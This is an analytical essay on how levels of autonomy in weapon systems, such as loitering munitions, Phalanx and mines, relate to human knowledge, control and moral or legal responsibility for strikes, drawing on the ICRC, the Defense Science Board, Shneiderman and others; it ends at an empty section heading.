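# Autonomy levels and human responsibility in weapon systems

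## The question and the terms it needs

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses this definition, under which such weapons are not new. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts mines and the close-in guns that defend warships against incoming missiles as autonomous weapons. Armed forces have mostly used the more complex kinds only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a human operator watching. The ICRC now sees those limits loosening as armies add artificial intelligence to targeting and invest in attack drones that search for their own targets.

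Engineers and officials often rank weapons by level of autonomy, meaning a position on a scale of how a human and a machine divide a task. Humans do less at higher levels, so it is easy to infer that they are also responsible for less. That inference is hard to assess while "autonomy" and "responsibility" each have several meanings.

### One strike, told twice

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar mounted on a truck. An operator finds the truck through a drone's camera, recognises the radar and presses a button to launch a missile. The missile destroys the radar and kills two farm workers walking behind a nearby wall.

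Now suppose that an army officer instead launches a loitering munition, an expendable drone that circles over an area until its sensors detect something to attack. Before launch, the officer sets the search area, a two-hour search period and a target profile. The profile is a generalised description that the sensor readings have to match, in this case a description of the radar's emissions. After forty minutes the readings match, and the munition dives, destroying the same radar and killing the same two people.

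In the version with the button, the operator saw this truck, chose when to strike and could have waited. No one had that role in the version with the munition. As the ICRC describes such weapons, the user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the force will fall. But the officer did choose the area, the hours, the target profile and whether to launch at all. Others also contributed, including the programmers who wrote the matching software, the commanders who cleared the weapon for use and the government that bought it. People in similar roles contributed to the operator's strike too, though few would think to ask about them when someone had plainly pressed a button. It is unclear whether the munition changes who must answer for the two deaths, or only which acts they must answer for.

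Weapons that fit the second account exist. In *Autonomous Systems*, a 2015 NATO essay collection for defence policymakers, Williams and Scharre describe the Israeli Harpy, which searches a wide area for enemy radars and flies into one that meets its target parameters. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a commentary by the British disarmament group Article 36, includes a passage from a 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts. According to the panel, armed drones or loitering munitions such as the Kargu-2 hunted down retreating forces in Libya in March 2020, and users had programmed the munitions to attack without a data link to an operator. The passage does not separate what the drones did from what the munitions did, so it does not establish that a Kargu-2 found and struck anyone on its own.

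### Automation, and two meanings of autonomy

Automation is the use of a machine to do a task that a human would otherwise do, usually by fixed rules. Engineers use "autonomy" to mean a machine's capacity to carry out a task after activation without further human input. Anti-lock brakes are automated but not autonomous, because they pump the brakes as a skilled driver would, but only while the driver is pressing the pedal. A thermostat is autonomous in this sense, since it keeps regulating the heating when nobody is home.

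Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines of a certain sophistication. In this usage, surveyed by Williams and Scharre, a toaster or a tripwire is automatic, a programmable thermostat is automated, and only a machine whose behaviour nobody could have predicted directly from its code is autonomous. Williams defends a version of the distinction in his own chapter. He says an automatic system turns a given input into a given output, whereas an autonomous one may respond differently to the same conditions. But he grants that the difference is "almost irrelevant" to deciding how much control humans ought to have. Mines support his point, because a mine's switch is no more sophisticated than a toaster's and neither device needs a human present, yet the mine kills whoever steps on it. An account of responsibility has to cover mines as well as machines that learn, and the engineers' functional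 sense of autonomy covers both.

Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, argues that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task. A self-driving car, for example, steers and brakes on its own, but its passenger picks the destination. A weapon with no crew aboard is not necessarily autonomous either. People on the ground control a Predator drone, and Williams counts them as part of the system.

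Moral philosophers use "autonomy" in a different sense, to mean self-government. Bellaby (2021) bases his argument in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* on this distinction. He holds that a machine can act autonomously without having autonomy in the moral sense, which requires an agent to be able to reason about its own ends, free of manipulation and coercion, and to reflect on the principles it acts from, including the most basic ones. Soldiers under orders meet this standard, even after severe training, because they can refuse. A weapon that learns from data may produce responses its programmers never considered, but it is filling gaps in its instructions and cannot question the instructions themselves. Bellaby thinks a machine that could question them would make a bad weapon, since it might disagree with the people who sent it.

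That is a demanding test, and Scharre would rather leave free will out of the definition because people still dispute whether humans have it. The functional sense of "autonomous" does not depend on the answer. It describes what a munition does after launch, without implying that the munition has a will of its own. The word "decision" can also suggest such a will. The ICRC notes that some advocates of these weapons speak of the system's "decision" to attack, and replies that a human always makes the decision to launch.

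### The critical functions and the loop

The two most important tasks for a weapon are selecting a target and applying force to it. These are called the critical functions, and a weapon that performs both autonomously is an autonomous weapon system. The ICRC excludes drones that fly themselves but wait for a person to pick the target, missiles that lock on to a target somebody has already chosen, and software that recommends targets to a human attacker. Its definition does not require artificial intelligence. The weapons on its list all apply force when sensor readings of heat, shape, speed, weight or radio signals match a target profile.

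A separate set of terms describes how much control a person has while the weapon operates. A human is in the loop if they must approve each engagement, on the loop if they can stop it, and off the loop if no human can intervene after launch. Many writers, including Scharre, say "out of the loop" instead of "off the loop". The operator with the button is in the loop. The officer with the loitering munition is on the loop if the munition sends back video and responds to an abort command, and off it if the link is down or never existed. Defences against missiles and rockets commonly run with a human on the loop, because a salvo arrives too fast for anyone to approve each shot. By 2015, at least 30 countries had or were developing such defences, according to a count that Williams and Scharre report.

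The loop covers only the time from activation to impact and leaves out what people decide beforehand. Two off-the-loop weapons may therefore have little else in common. One might have a narrow target profile and fly for ten minutes over open sea, while the other has a broad profile and flies for a whole day over a town. Human control is a broader concept, meaning the dependence of a weapon's behavior on human decisions made before or during its use.

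### What "responsible" can mean

Causal responsibility is the share of an outcome due to a party's contribution, whether or not that party is to blame. A faulty sensor can be causally responsible for a missile hitting a house. But responsibility can also mean a duty that comes with a role. The officer who launches the munition, for example, is responsible for checking the search area, and has that duty before anything goes wrong.

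A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. An officer who knowingly launches a weapon into a crowded market deserves blame, even if nobody finds out. Legal liability depends on the consequences that a legal system attaches to an act or an office, and it can fall on a party that did nothing blameworthy. For example, a state may owe compensation for an unlawful strike even if none of its soldiers committed a crime. Accountability means having to answer for an outcome to a body that can impose consequences. A defence minister is accountable for the deaths of the two farm workers if a parliamentary inquiry can summon her to explain them and force her from office.

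A minister may have to answer for deaths she neither caused nor could have prevented, and a careless programmer may deserve blame that no court or inquiry will ever assign. Somebody may therefore be morally to blame even when nobody is legally at fault, and the fact that a minister is accountable does not show that anyone is morally to blame.

Moral responsibility usually depends on knowledge and control. The person must have known, or been in a position to know, what was likely to follow, and must have had some real influence over whether it did. If the farm workers came round the wall a second after the missile left, the operator did not know enough to be blamed for their deaths, unless there was reason to expect people on that path. If the officer's munition hit a bus because of a software fault that no test could have found, it is doubtful that the officer had the knowledge or the control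 needed to be responsible for hitting it. The officer still controlled the launch, though, and knew that it carried some risk.

Bellaby uses slightly different tests, drawn from law, medicine, engineering and the rules of war. He considers whether a person had a duty of care, whether they knew or should have known what the decision implied, and how far their act contributed to the harm. By these tests, a diligent programmer bears a little responsibility, because other people later choose to use the weapon, set its parameters and launch it. Commanders bear much more, because they decide whether to deploy the weapon and against whom, and keeping themselves informed is part of their profession. The policymakers who gave commanders the weapon are among the most to blame. Bellaby denies that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so blaming the commander in full does not reduce the policymaker's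 blame.

His treatment of the soldier who physically presses the launch button is less convincing. He calls this soldier causally insignificant because a refusal would not affect the outcome. But if the outcome would have been the same only because somebody else would have pressed the button, the soldier who did press it still caused the launch.

Control is the harder problem in Bellaby's account. He argues that politicians and officers should be punished for a learning weapon's unjustified killings as if they had done the killing themselves, though he accepts that they can neither direct the particular attack nor reasonably predict it. He takes this as a reason not to field such weapons. Others conclude that such punishment would be unfair, and that some harms fall into a responsibility gap, where someone ought to be responsible but no one can fairly be held responsible.

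### Three rules of war

Many of a soldier's role duties come from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only military objectives, combatants, and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or minimise harm to civilians.

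These rules apply to both versions of the radar strike. Two civilian deaths do not by themselves make either version unlawful, because proportionality depends on what the attacker could have expected before the strike. The operator can apply the rules to the truck on the screen, but the officer has to apply them in advance to any strike the munition might carry out in the search area during the two hours. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits on targets and surroundings, and it insists that people must make the legal judgement and cannot delegate it to a machine.

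### Three ways in which autonomy might substitute for responsibility

The claim that autonomy substitutes for responsibility can mean any of three things. The strongest version is that the machine itself becomes responsible. The munition, not the officer, would then be to blame for the farm workers' deaths, much as a soldier would be if he opened fire without orders. This version holds only if a machine can properly be blamed, so it depends on the moral sense of autonomy.

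A more modest reading treats the level of autonomy as a proxy for whether a human is responsible, which doesn't require thinking the munition guilty of anything. If a human is in the loop, that human is responsible, and if everyone is off the loop, perhaps nobody is. The proxy might be right in every case, or only in most.

The remaining reading is that a higher level of autonomy reduces the human's duty or removes it altogether. An officer might argue that, because she had launched a weapon that could find radars by itself, she no longer had to find out who lived near them. This reading concerns the responsibility that comes with her role, although an officer who had no duty to find out would usually not be blamed for failing to do so.

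The later sections test all three claims, which are independent of one another. Someone who finds it absurd to blame a machine can still take "off the loop" as a sign that no human is to blame. And even if a weapon's autonomy level reliably indicated who is responsible, it would not follow that an officer may choose a more autonomous weapon in order to bear less responsibility.

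## What levels of autonomy measure

A weapon's level of autonomy can serve as a proxy for human responsibility only if the level tracks something responsibility depends on, such as what people knew or could influence. Engineers working on remote-controlled undersea vehicles developed the best-known scale to describe how an operator and a computer share a job.

### The ten-level scale

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people on the surface control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Computers were becoming small and cheap enough to take over parts of the work. Their group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was developing an arm that could unscrew a nut from a bolt by itself and give control back when the operator pulled on a stick. Sheridan and Verplank ranked ten of the many possible arrangements between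 steering such an arm by hand and leaving it to the computer. The table paraphrases the most commonly cited version, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
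| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Chooses and acts, ignoring the human |

The levels measure several things rather than a single quantity. From level 1 to level 4, the computer does more of the work of finding options. Levels 5 and 6 concern permission. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human agrees, and at level 6 it acts unless the human objects. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts whether or not the human agrees, and the levels differ mainly in what the human is told afterwards.

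For a weapon, some of these differences matter much more than others. Going from level 5 to level 6 moves the human from in the loop to on the loop. Going from level 7 to level 10 is three times as far on the scale, but doesn't change whether anyone could have prevented the shot.

### Four functions instead of one

Parasuraman and colleagues kept the idea of levels but gave a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A system can have a high level for one function and a low level for another. They wanted designers to choose levels mainly by their effects on the people involved, including mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary criteria.

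Phalanx, a close-in gun that defends warships, shows why the separation is useful. According to *Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024), a human has to activate the gun, which then searches for, tracks and fires at anything that fits a preset profile, such as a certain speed and angle of approach. Operators set the upper and lower limits of the profile, supervise the gun while it runs and can physically disable it. The design dates from the 1970s and uses no artificial intelligence.

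Suppose in manual mode the radar and software still find, track and assess an object, but the gun fires only after a sailor presses a button. In automatic mode, the gun fires unless a sailor stops it. The scores below are illustrative. A 7 means the machine performs the step by itself and displays the result.

| Function | Manual mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 7 | 7 |
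| Analysing it | 7 | 7 |
| Deciding | 5 | 6 |
| Acting | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6.75 |

The averages differ by a quarter of a point, yet only the gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon system. Averaging is also dubious because the levels are ranks, and nobody has shown that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 2 to 3. Using only the score for deciding avoids averaging but ignores the other scores. A lookout who scans the horizon and fires a machine gun by hand, with software that suggests one target, would score 4. That is one step below Phalanx in manual mode, although the lookout does nearly everything and the sailor at the Phalanx console only presses a button.

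Even the score for deciding can change with the target's speed while the gun's settings stay the same. Suppose the gun classifies an object as a threat when it is four kilometres away and opens fire at two. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 40 seconds to cover those two kilometres, which may be long enough for a sailor to notice a mistake and stop the gun. A missile flying at 800 metres per second takes two and a half seconds. The sailor's veto is then almost useless, and a score of 7 describes the arrangement better than a 6.

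Other weapons are just as hard to rank. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, divide a weapon's functions into trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. On their account, a precision-guided munition has autonomous mobility and triggering, and sometimes autonomous navigation, but not autonomous targeting. Only targeting is autonomous in the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, which finds targets with motion detectors. Counting autonomous functions would rank the guided munition well above the sentry gun, even though only the sentry gun finds its own targets.

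### The advice to abandon levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, recommends that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy altogether. The Board's task force had reviewed many of the Pentagon-funded studies of levels and found them unhelpful to designers and in some ways harmful.

One objection was that a mission consists of many functions, several of which run at once, and the human's part in each can change from minute to minute. A computer might keep a drone on course while a human studies the camera image and software monitors the engine. The drone is then operating at several levels of autonomy, so a single level can't accurately describe the whole vehicle, let alone the whole mission.

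The Board also thought that military planners had misread Sheridan. His levels described how a human and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but planners used them as development roadmaps, as if each level were a harder engineering problem than the one below. In the Board's view, this led them to build computer functions when they should have looked for the best combination of human and machine. The resulting designs were brittle. They worked in expected conditions but needed extra people when conditions changed.

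The Board reported that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single drone combat air patrol. The growth in data from the Predator drone required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) likewise disputes the belief that automation reduces the need for manpower, since operators take on the new work of monitoring it. The Predator figures are weaker evidence against autonomy levels themselves, because by the Board's own account commanders had gone from expecting 20 drone orbits to demanding 85 around the clock, which would have strained the workforce whatever scale the designers had used.

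As a replacement, the Board proposed examining each system from three sides: which people in the chain of command each function serves, how the division of work shifts during a mission, and what the wider system gives up in exchange for the autonomy. For the munition that hunts radars, this would bring in the officer who sets the search area and the commanders above her, and show that people do nearly all their work before launch. One of the trade-offs on the Board's list is called "responsibility", but it concerns the balance between short-term and long-term goals, not blame. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to industry by the head of the Pentagon's working group on autonomy, starts from the Board's definition of autonomy and its three-sided framework.

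The Board believed that the armed forces were using too little autonomy, partly because talk of levels encouraged commanders to imagine machines beyond anyone's control. To calm such fears, it insisted that humans supervise every autonomous system to some degree. For a munition without a data link, though, supervision can only mean limits that people set in advance, and calling this supervision does not show that the limits are adequate.

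### Capability and permission

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) agree with the Board, though not fully independently, because the Board had drawn on earlier work by David Woods, one of the four researchers. They also argue that "autonomy" covers at least two things. Self-sufficiency is the capability to manage a task without help. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, and it depends largely on what people allow.

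A machine's capabilities and the freedom people give it do not always match. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than their managers allowed, but a large team of engineers directed them in detail because a mistake would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, in which people let a machine operate more freely than its capabilities justify. A landmine is a good example, since it cannot tell a soldier from a child. A one-dimensional scale cannot place either machine well, because each is high in one respect and low in the other. Scharre and Michael Horowitz, another American defence analyst, go further and count three dimensions.

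Bradshaw and colleagues list seven objections to levels. Several matter only to designers, such as the objection that levels give software engineers too little guidance. Two bear more directly on responsibility. The first is that the levels are not reliably in order, because it is often unclear which of two arrangements is more autonomous. If so, a higher level does not always mean the human does less.

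The second difficulty is that autonomy depends on the situation as well as the task. A home thermostat would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A munition that reliably recognises military radars over an empty desert might do badly near an airport full of other transmitters. The machine and its level would be the same in both places, but an officer who launched it at the airport would bear much more responsibility. Giving each function its own level, as Parasuraman and colleagues do, does not remove this difficulty, because all four levels can stay the same while the surroundings change.

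Bradshaw and colleagues also remark that "only people are held responsible for consequences" and that only people decide how much authority a machine gets. This accurately describes current practice and is evidence against the idea that a machine takes over responsibility as its level of autonomy rises. But they do not argue for the claim, and it leaves open whether the people held responsible deserve to be.

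### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen, a Dutch specialist in human factors, reaches a similar position using an idea from economics. Herbert Simon argued that human rationality is bounded because people can reason only about a simplified model of a world too complicated for them. Schraagen argues that machines have bounded autonomy in the same sense, because they function without help only within a simplified model of their surroundings, and the real environment is always more varied than the model.

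Schraagen starts from a much stricter account by the human-factors engineer David Kaber (2018). For Kaber, an autonomous agent must be able to survive in its environment, perform without assistance, and govern itself, which includes setting its own goals. An agent that lacks any of these abilities is merely automated, so autonomy has no levels. Phalanx meets the first two conditions in the naval setting it was built for but fails the third, and Schraagen thinks every other current weapon would fail as well. He finds this conclusion unhelpful because the weapons would be just as lethal under another name. He therefore relaxes the conditions and counts a machine as boundedly autonomous if, for example, it pursues goals that people have set.

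Schraagen then separates "platform autonomy", a weapon's capacity to select and engage targets on its own, from "mission autonomy", which concerns what the weapon should do and within which constraints. Despite its name, mission autonomy is the work of humans, often hundreds of them, who design and test the weapon, plan the operation and give the orders. He compares considering only what happens after activation to blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by the way the hospital organised its work.

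This restores much of what the ten levels omit, but Schraagen takes it too far. He holds that loitering munitions are not different in kind from guided missiles, because people program target parameters into both, and that both are "ultimately under human control". But people also decide how much pressure sets off a landmine. If setting a parameter were enough for control, almost every weapon would be under control, and we could no longer use the word to distinguish careful use from reckless use. How much the parameters rule out surely matters more, and a narrow target profile over open sea rules out far more than a broad one over a town. Schraagen partly accepts this when he describes loitering munitions as less bounded than guided missiles.

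### What a scale is good for

Scales of autonomy remain useful for their original purpose of describing what the human does and what the machine does, which allows designs to be compared in a test. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment that varied which steps of a control task fell to the human and which to the computer. Performance was significantly worse when the two generated options together than when either did so alone. Letting the computer choose among the options reduced the human's workload and improved situation awareness, but it improved performance only slightly.

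The researchers would have struggled to say what they were comparing without some scheme of levels. But their results suggest that a level doesn't measure quality, since a shared arrangement did worse than both of the unshared ones. A designer who moves a system one step down the scale to keep the human more involved may make the result worse.

It is also uncertain how far such laboratory findings apply on a warship. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want researchers to move from studying constrained, artificial situations to studying the problems that designers of real workplaces face.

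The scales omit the conditions under which an operator decides. Suppose two sailors on different ships operate manual Phalanx consoles. Each has to press a button before the gun fires, so both arrangements score 5 for deciding. The first sailor has a camera image, a list of civilian flights and half a minute to decide, and may hold fire if in doubt. The ship is in open ocean, with narrow limits on what the gun may engage. The second sailor has a symbol on a screen, three seconds to decide and orders to approve every target the software proposes. That ship is in a busy strait, with wide limits on what the gun may engage. If either gun shot down an airliner, an inquiry would want to know all of these details, which the score leaves out, before it blamed anyone.

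An operator's share of the work can also shrink while the duties of the role stay as heavy. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a chapter in a survey of human-factors research, describes how automation had created jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The operator in such a job is responsible overall for controlling a system that mostly runs without help. Responsibility here means the duties of a role, so it does not establish that the operator deserves blame when something goes wrong. But it does mean that the share of tasks, which a level measures, is a poor guide even to who has which duties.

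Officials and journalists need a short way to talk about weapons, and even a rough scale can help. A listener who hears "on the loop", for example, learns that somebody can stop the weapon. But the shorthand seems to have worked badly in the Pentagon, where the Defense Science Board found that competing definitions of autonomy had confused developers, procurement officers, operators and commanders. This was a task force's impression rather than a measurement, but it counts against a scale defended mainly as easy to understand.

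A better description can fit in one sentence, such as "Phalanx finds and fires at fast incoming objects by itself, within limits the crew has set, unless a sailor stops it." An official can follow this without knowing any scale. Adding a level number does little harm, but a number alone leaves listeners to guess how long the sailor had to step in and how wide the limits were, and a high number tempts them to guess that no human was much involved.

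## The argument for assessing autonomy and responsibility separately

A designer could try to repair the levels by adding what they leave out, such as how long the operator had to decide. Another response is to stop expecting any scale of autonomy to answer questions about responsibility, and to assess the two separately. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A level of autonomy describes who performs a task, the human or the machine.
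2. Whether a person is responsible for an outcome depends on what that person knew, what they could control, and which role and duties they had.
3. Either of these can change while the other stays the same.

If all three are true, no level by itself settles who is responsible.

The first premise is slightly too simple, because the middle levels of the ten-level scale also indicate whether the human has a veto. The second premise is about moral blame. Holding a particular position may be enough to make someone accountable, but whether they hold it doesn't depend on the machine's abilities either.

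Most of the dispute is over whether autonomy and responsibility vary separately. The argument for assessing them separately requires only that two cases can share an autonomy level and differ in who is responsible. If they can, the level alone does not determine who is responsible. The level can also change while responsibility stays the same, which undermines an officer's claim that her duties shrank when she switched to a more autonomous weapon.

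### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the officer with the radar-hunting munition, a civilian weather station in the search area has begun using a transmitter that matches the target profile. In one version, an intelligence report about the station reaches the officer an hour before launch, and she launches anyway. In another, she launches without having received the report because a clerk forgot to forward it. The munition, its settings, the deaths at the station and the level of autonomy on any scale are the same in both versions. But the officer is to blame for the deaths if she read the report, while she may not be if she never received it, and some of the blame then probably belongs to the clerk.

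The autonomy level can also rise without changing anyone's duties, as in jobs where an operator supervises a system that mostly runs itself. A warship's captain has to keep airliners safe from the ship's gun in both manual and automatic mode, but the mode changes how she does it. In manual mode she can rely partly on a sailor to check each object before firing, while in automatic mode she has to study civilian flight routes and set the gun's limits beforehand, because there may be no time later.

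*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* reports a proposed rule from Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods that forbids people to deploy a robot unless the human and robot together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The rule applies equally to a remote-controlled robot and one that runs without help.

Armies already separate autonomy from responsibility when they delegate to people. The Strategy Bridge's *Warbot Ethics* compares robots with human subordinates. Nobody would let a lieutenant use nuclear weapons or make a president approve each rifle shot, so commanders decide how much freedom each subordinate gets and remain accountable for that decision. The comparison is good as far as accountability goes. But unlike a munition, a lieutenant who abuses her freedom can take a share of the blame. Delegation to people therefore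 doesn't show whether that share would pass to the commander or to nobody if a weapon took her place.

### Three dimensions of autonomy

Scharre and Horowitz's three dimensions help explain why people conflate these matters. They argue that the word "autonomy" covers three different properties, which Scharre sets out in his chapter of Williams and Scharre's collection. The first is the command relationship between human and machine, meaning whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. The second is the sophistication of the machine's decision-making. The third is the type of decision or function the machine takes over.

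Scharre holds that these properties are independent. A mine and a toaster, for example, differ only in the task they perform. A drone that can tell one model of tank from another, but waits for permission to fire, is far more sophisticated than a mine and gives a human much more control. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a talk given to diplomats by the think tank where Scharre worked, ranks the type of task as the most important of the three properties.

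This supports only part of the argument. It shows that people cannot infer a loss of control from a machine's sophistication, since such a machine may still wait for approval. But responsibility is not one of the dimensions, and the command relationship is a poor substitute for it. Like the loop terms it relies on, the command relationship leaves out what people decide before launch, and a human who can intervene may not know when to do so.

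### Automation and control as two axes

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the American computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) puts human control and automation on separate axes. He argues that the ten-level scale led designers to see them as opposite ends of a single line, so that any increase in automation had to reduce human control. He admits that he repeated this idea in his own textbook. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Shneiderman finds the same trade-off in the car industry's levels of driving automation, which run from 0, where the human does everything, to 5, where the car drives itself everywhere.

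Shneiderman replaces the line with a square that has automation along the bottom and human control up the side. A surgical robot can be high on both, because it lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs. Piano playing has high control and low automation, which people prefer. An airbag has high automation and low control, because nobody has time to approve its deployment during a crash. Shneiderman thinks designers should often aim for high automation with high control, especially in complicated tasks that people don't yet understand well. He makes an exception for devices that have to act fast, but demands very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use.

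Automation and human control can each be excessive. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on one sensor. The designers believed the software could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots were not trained to override it. An example of excessive human control is a car that starts for a drunk driver when a breath test linked to the ignition would have prevented it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a review, keeps both warnings and stresses that the right mix depends on context. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) is stricter than Shneiderman and treats high autonomy with low human control as a problem in general. Its example is a trading algorithm that can destabilise a market before any trader reacts, which makes the traders' authority over it meaningless.

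Shneiderman supports his model with examples rather than measurements, and he gives no unit for either axis. Examples are enough for his main point, because one surgical robot that gives the surgeon more control shows that automation doesn't always reduce it. The model is less helpful for assigning blame. Shneiderman wants designers to clarify who is responsible, but he doesn't say how to decide who that is when something goes wrong.

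### Four weapons on a grid

In such a grid for weapons, autonomy can mean how far the weapon performs the critical functions without further human input, and control can mean how far its behaviour depends on human decisions made before or during its use.

| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | An unmarked minefield | A tightly confined defensive gun |
| Low autonomy | Hurried approval of a machine's recommendation | A remotely piloted strike with good information |

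In the remotely piloted strike, a crew on the ground has watched one truck through a drone's camera for an hour. They have seen who got in and out, and they can wait or call off the attack. Autonomy is low because people choose the target and decide to fire, although the missile steers itself for the last few seconds. Control is high because a different decision by the crew would have changed the result. Control also depends on the crew's information. If they had only a blurred picture and a rumour about the driver, the drone would be just as autonomous, but they would have much less control over whom they killed.

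In the hurried approval, software proposes buildings to bomb and an officer has twenty seconds to accept or reject each one. She sees only an address and a confidence score. No strike goes ahead without her approval, so autonomy is low for the critical functions, even though the software does nearly all the analysis. Her control is also low, because the same buildings would be hit if a program clicked "accept" for her. Firlej and Taeihagh cite a similar point from an American delegation to United Nations talks on these weapons. The delegation said that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes exercises little if any judgement, but that people can also exercise judgement through automation.

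The defensive gun shows how that could work. Phalanx in automatic mode has high autonomy. Canellas and Haga (2016), in *Lost in Translation*, quote a description in which it even assesses whether it has killed the target. But suppose the ship is in open ocean far from any air route, and the crew switches the gun on for ten minutes during a missile attack, set to fire only at objects that approach the ship faster than any airliner flies. They can also disable it by hand, a safeguard that CNAS stresses in case a weapon does not respond to a command to stop. What the gun shoots at depends heavily on the crew's decisions, although they made most of them before the missiles appeared.

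The mines in the unmarked minefield also select and strike targets without human intervention, so their autonomy is high. The soldiers who laid them chose where to put them, but no one decides who steps on one or when, and no one can switch them off. A fence, warning signs and an accurate map would increase human control without changing the mines.

Shneiderman places these weapons differently, putting defensive weapons under high automation and low human control, and landmines under low automation and low control, next to mousetraps. His placements differ mainly because he defines the axes differently. He measures automation by how much a computer does, and a mine has no computer. He also assesses control at the moment of action, when a crew under missile attack has no time to intervene, whereas the grid above counts the limits the crew set earlier. Even his placements show that automation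 can vary without control varying, since mines and defensive weapons have equally little control but are at opposite ends of the automation axis.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, in her chapter of the Williams and Scharre collection, also denies that a tripwire mine is autonomous. She classes it as automated because its behaviour is fixed and largely predictable. She does count as autonomous a type of sea mine that releases a torpedo when a ship passes, which then engages a target. Anyone who shares her view can replace the minefield with an uncharted field of these sea mines, and the grid still has a weapon with high autonomy and low control.

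The grid doesn't measure responsibility, and responsibility doesn't follow control in any simple way. Each weapon could kill a civilian, but the blame would fall differently. If the drone crew saw a child beside the truck and fired, they are to blame. If the officer with twenty seconds to decide approved a strike on a family's home, she may deserve some blame for going along with the arrangement, but whoever set the pace and hid the evidence from her deserves more. The gun's crew might be blameless if a private jet flew at the ship through airspace that every pilot had been told to avoid. The soldiers or commanders who left a minefield unmarked are plainly to blame for the death of a farmer who walks into it years later, though they had no control when he died. They are at fault for giving up control when they could have kept some. Philosophers call following blame back to an earlier choice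 "tracing".

Somebody may still be fully responsible for a weapon that is under little human control. "Nobody could have stopped it" is therefore an incomplete defence, because anyone who offers it also has to explain why people released a weapon that nobody could stop.

### Responsibility as something people allocate

In *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots*, Noorman and Johnson (2014) give a different argument for separating autonomy from responsibility. They argue that people use "autonomy" as a metaphor when they talk about military robots, and that the metaphor hides how the robots work. The metaphor makes it natural to ask who could answer for an independent agent. They say the questions about responsibility change significantly once we look at how designers understand and build autonomy. With the radar-hunting munition, for example, we would ask who chose how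 closely a signal has to match the profile, who tested that choice, and who accepted the remaining error rate.

Noorman's earlier *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) argues that the people involved determine whether, and how far, humans are responsible for a robot's behaviour through continuing negotiation. They negotiate what the technology should do, what responsibility means and how best to assign it. Johnson and Noorman (2014), in *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare*, an article for a military readership, describe responsibility as a set of practices. They grant that it may at first seem wrong to hold humans responsible for what an autonomous robot does. According to Reason's *Deborah Johnson on Human Responsibility Keeping Robots in Check*, Johnson expects the ordinary mechanisms of liability, insurance and public criticism to keep humans responsible.

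If people allocate responsibility, they can reallocate it without changing the machine. A defence ministry could decide that the commander who orders a launch must answer for every strike, and later decide that the office that certified the software must answer too. Champagne and Tonkens go further in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposing that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for a robot's actions in advance, even without any other causal link to them.

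This account works well for accountability and for the duties of a role, which institutions do assign. It works less well for moral blame. Suppose the manufacturer, the ministry and the generals agree that the most junior operator is responsible for any error. Their agreement settles who will be punished, but it doesn't make an operator who had twenty seconds to decide more blameworthy. Negotiation can produce an unfair result, and to call it unfair we need a standard outside the negotiation, such as what the operator knew and could control. Noorman and Johnson give good reason to think that a machine's capacities don't determine who is responsible, but they don't show that whatever people agree on is right.

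### The objection that extra axes confuse

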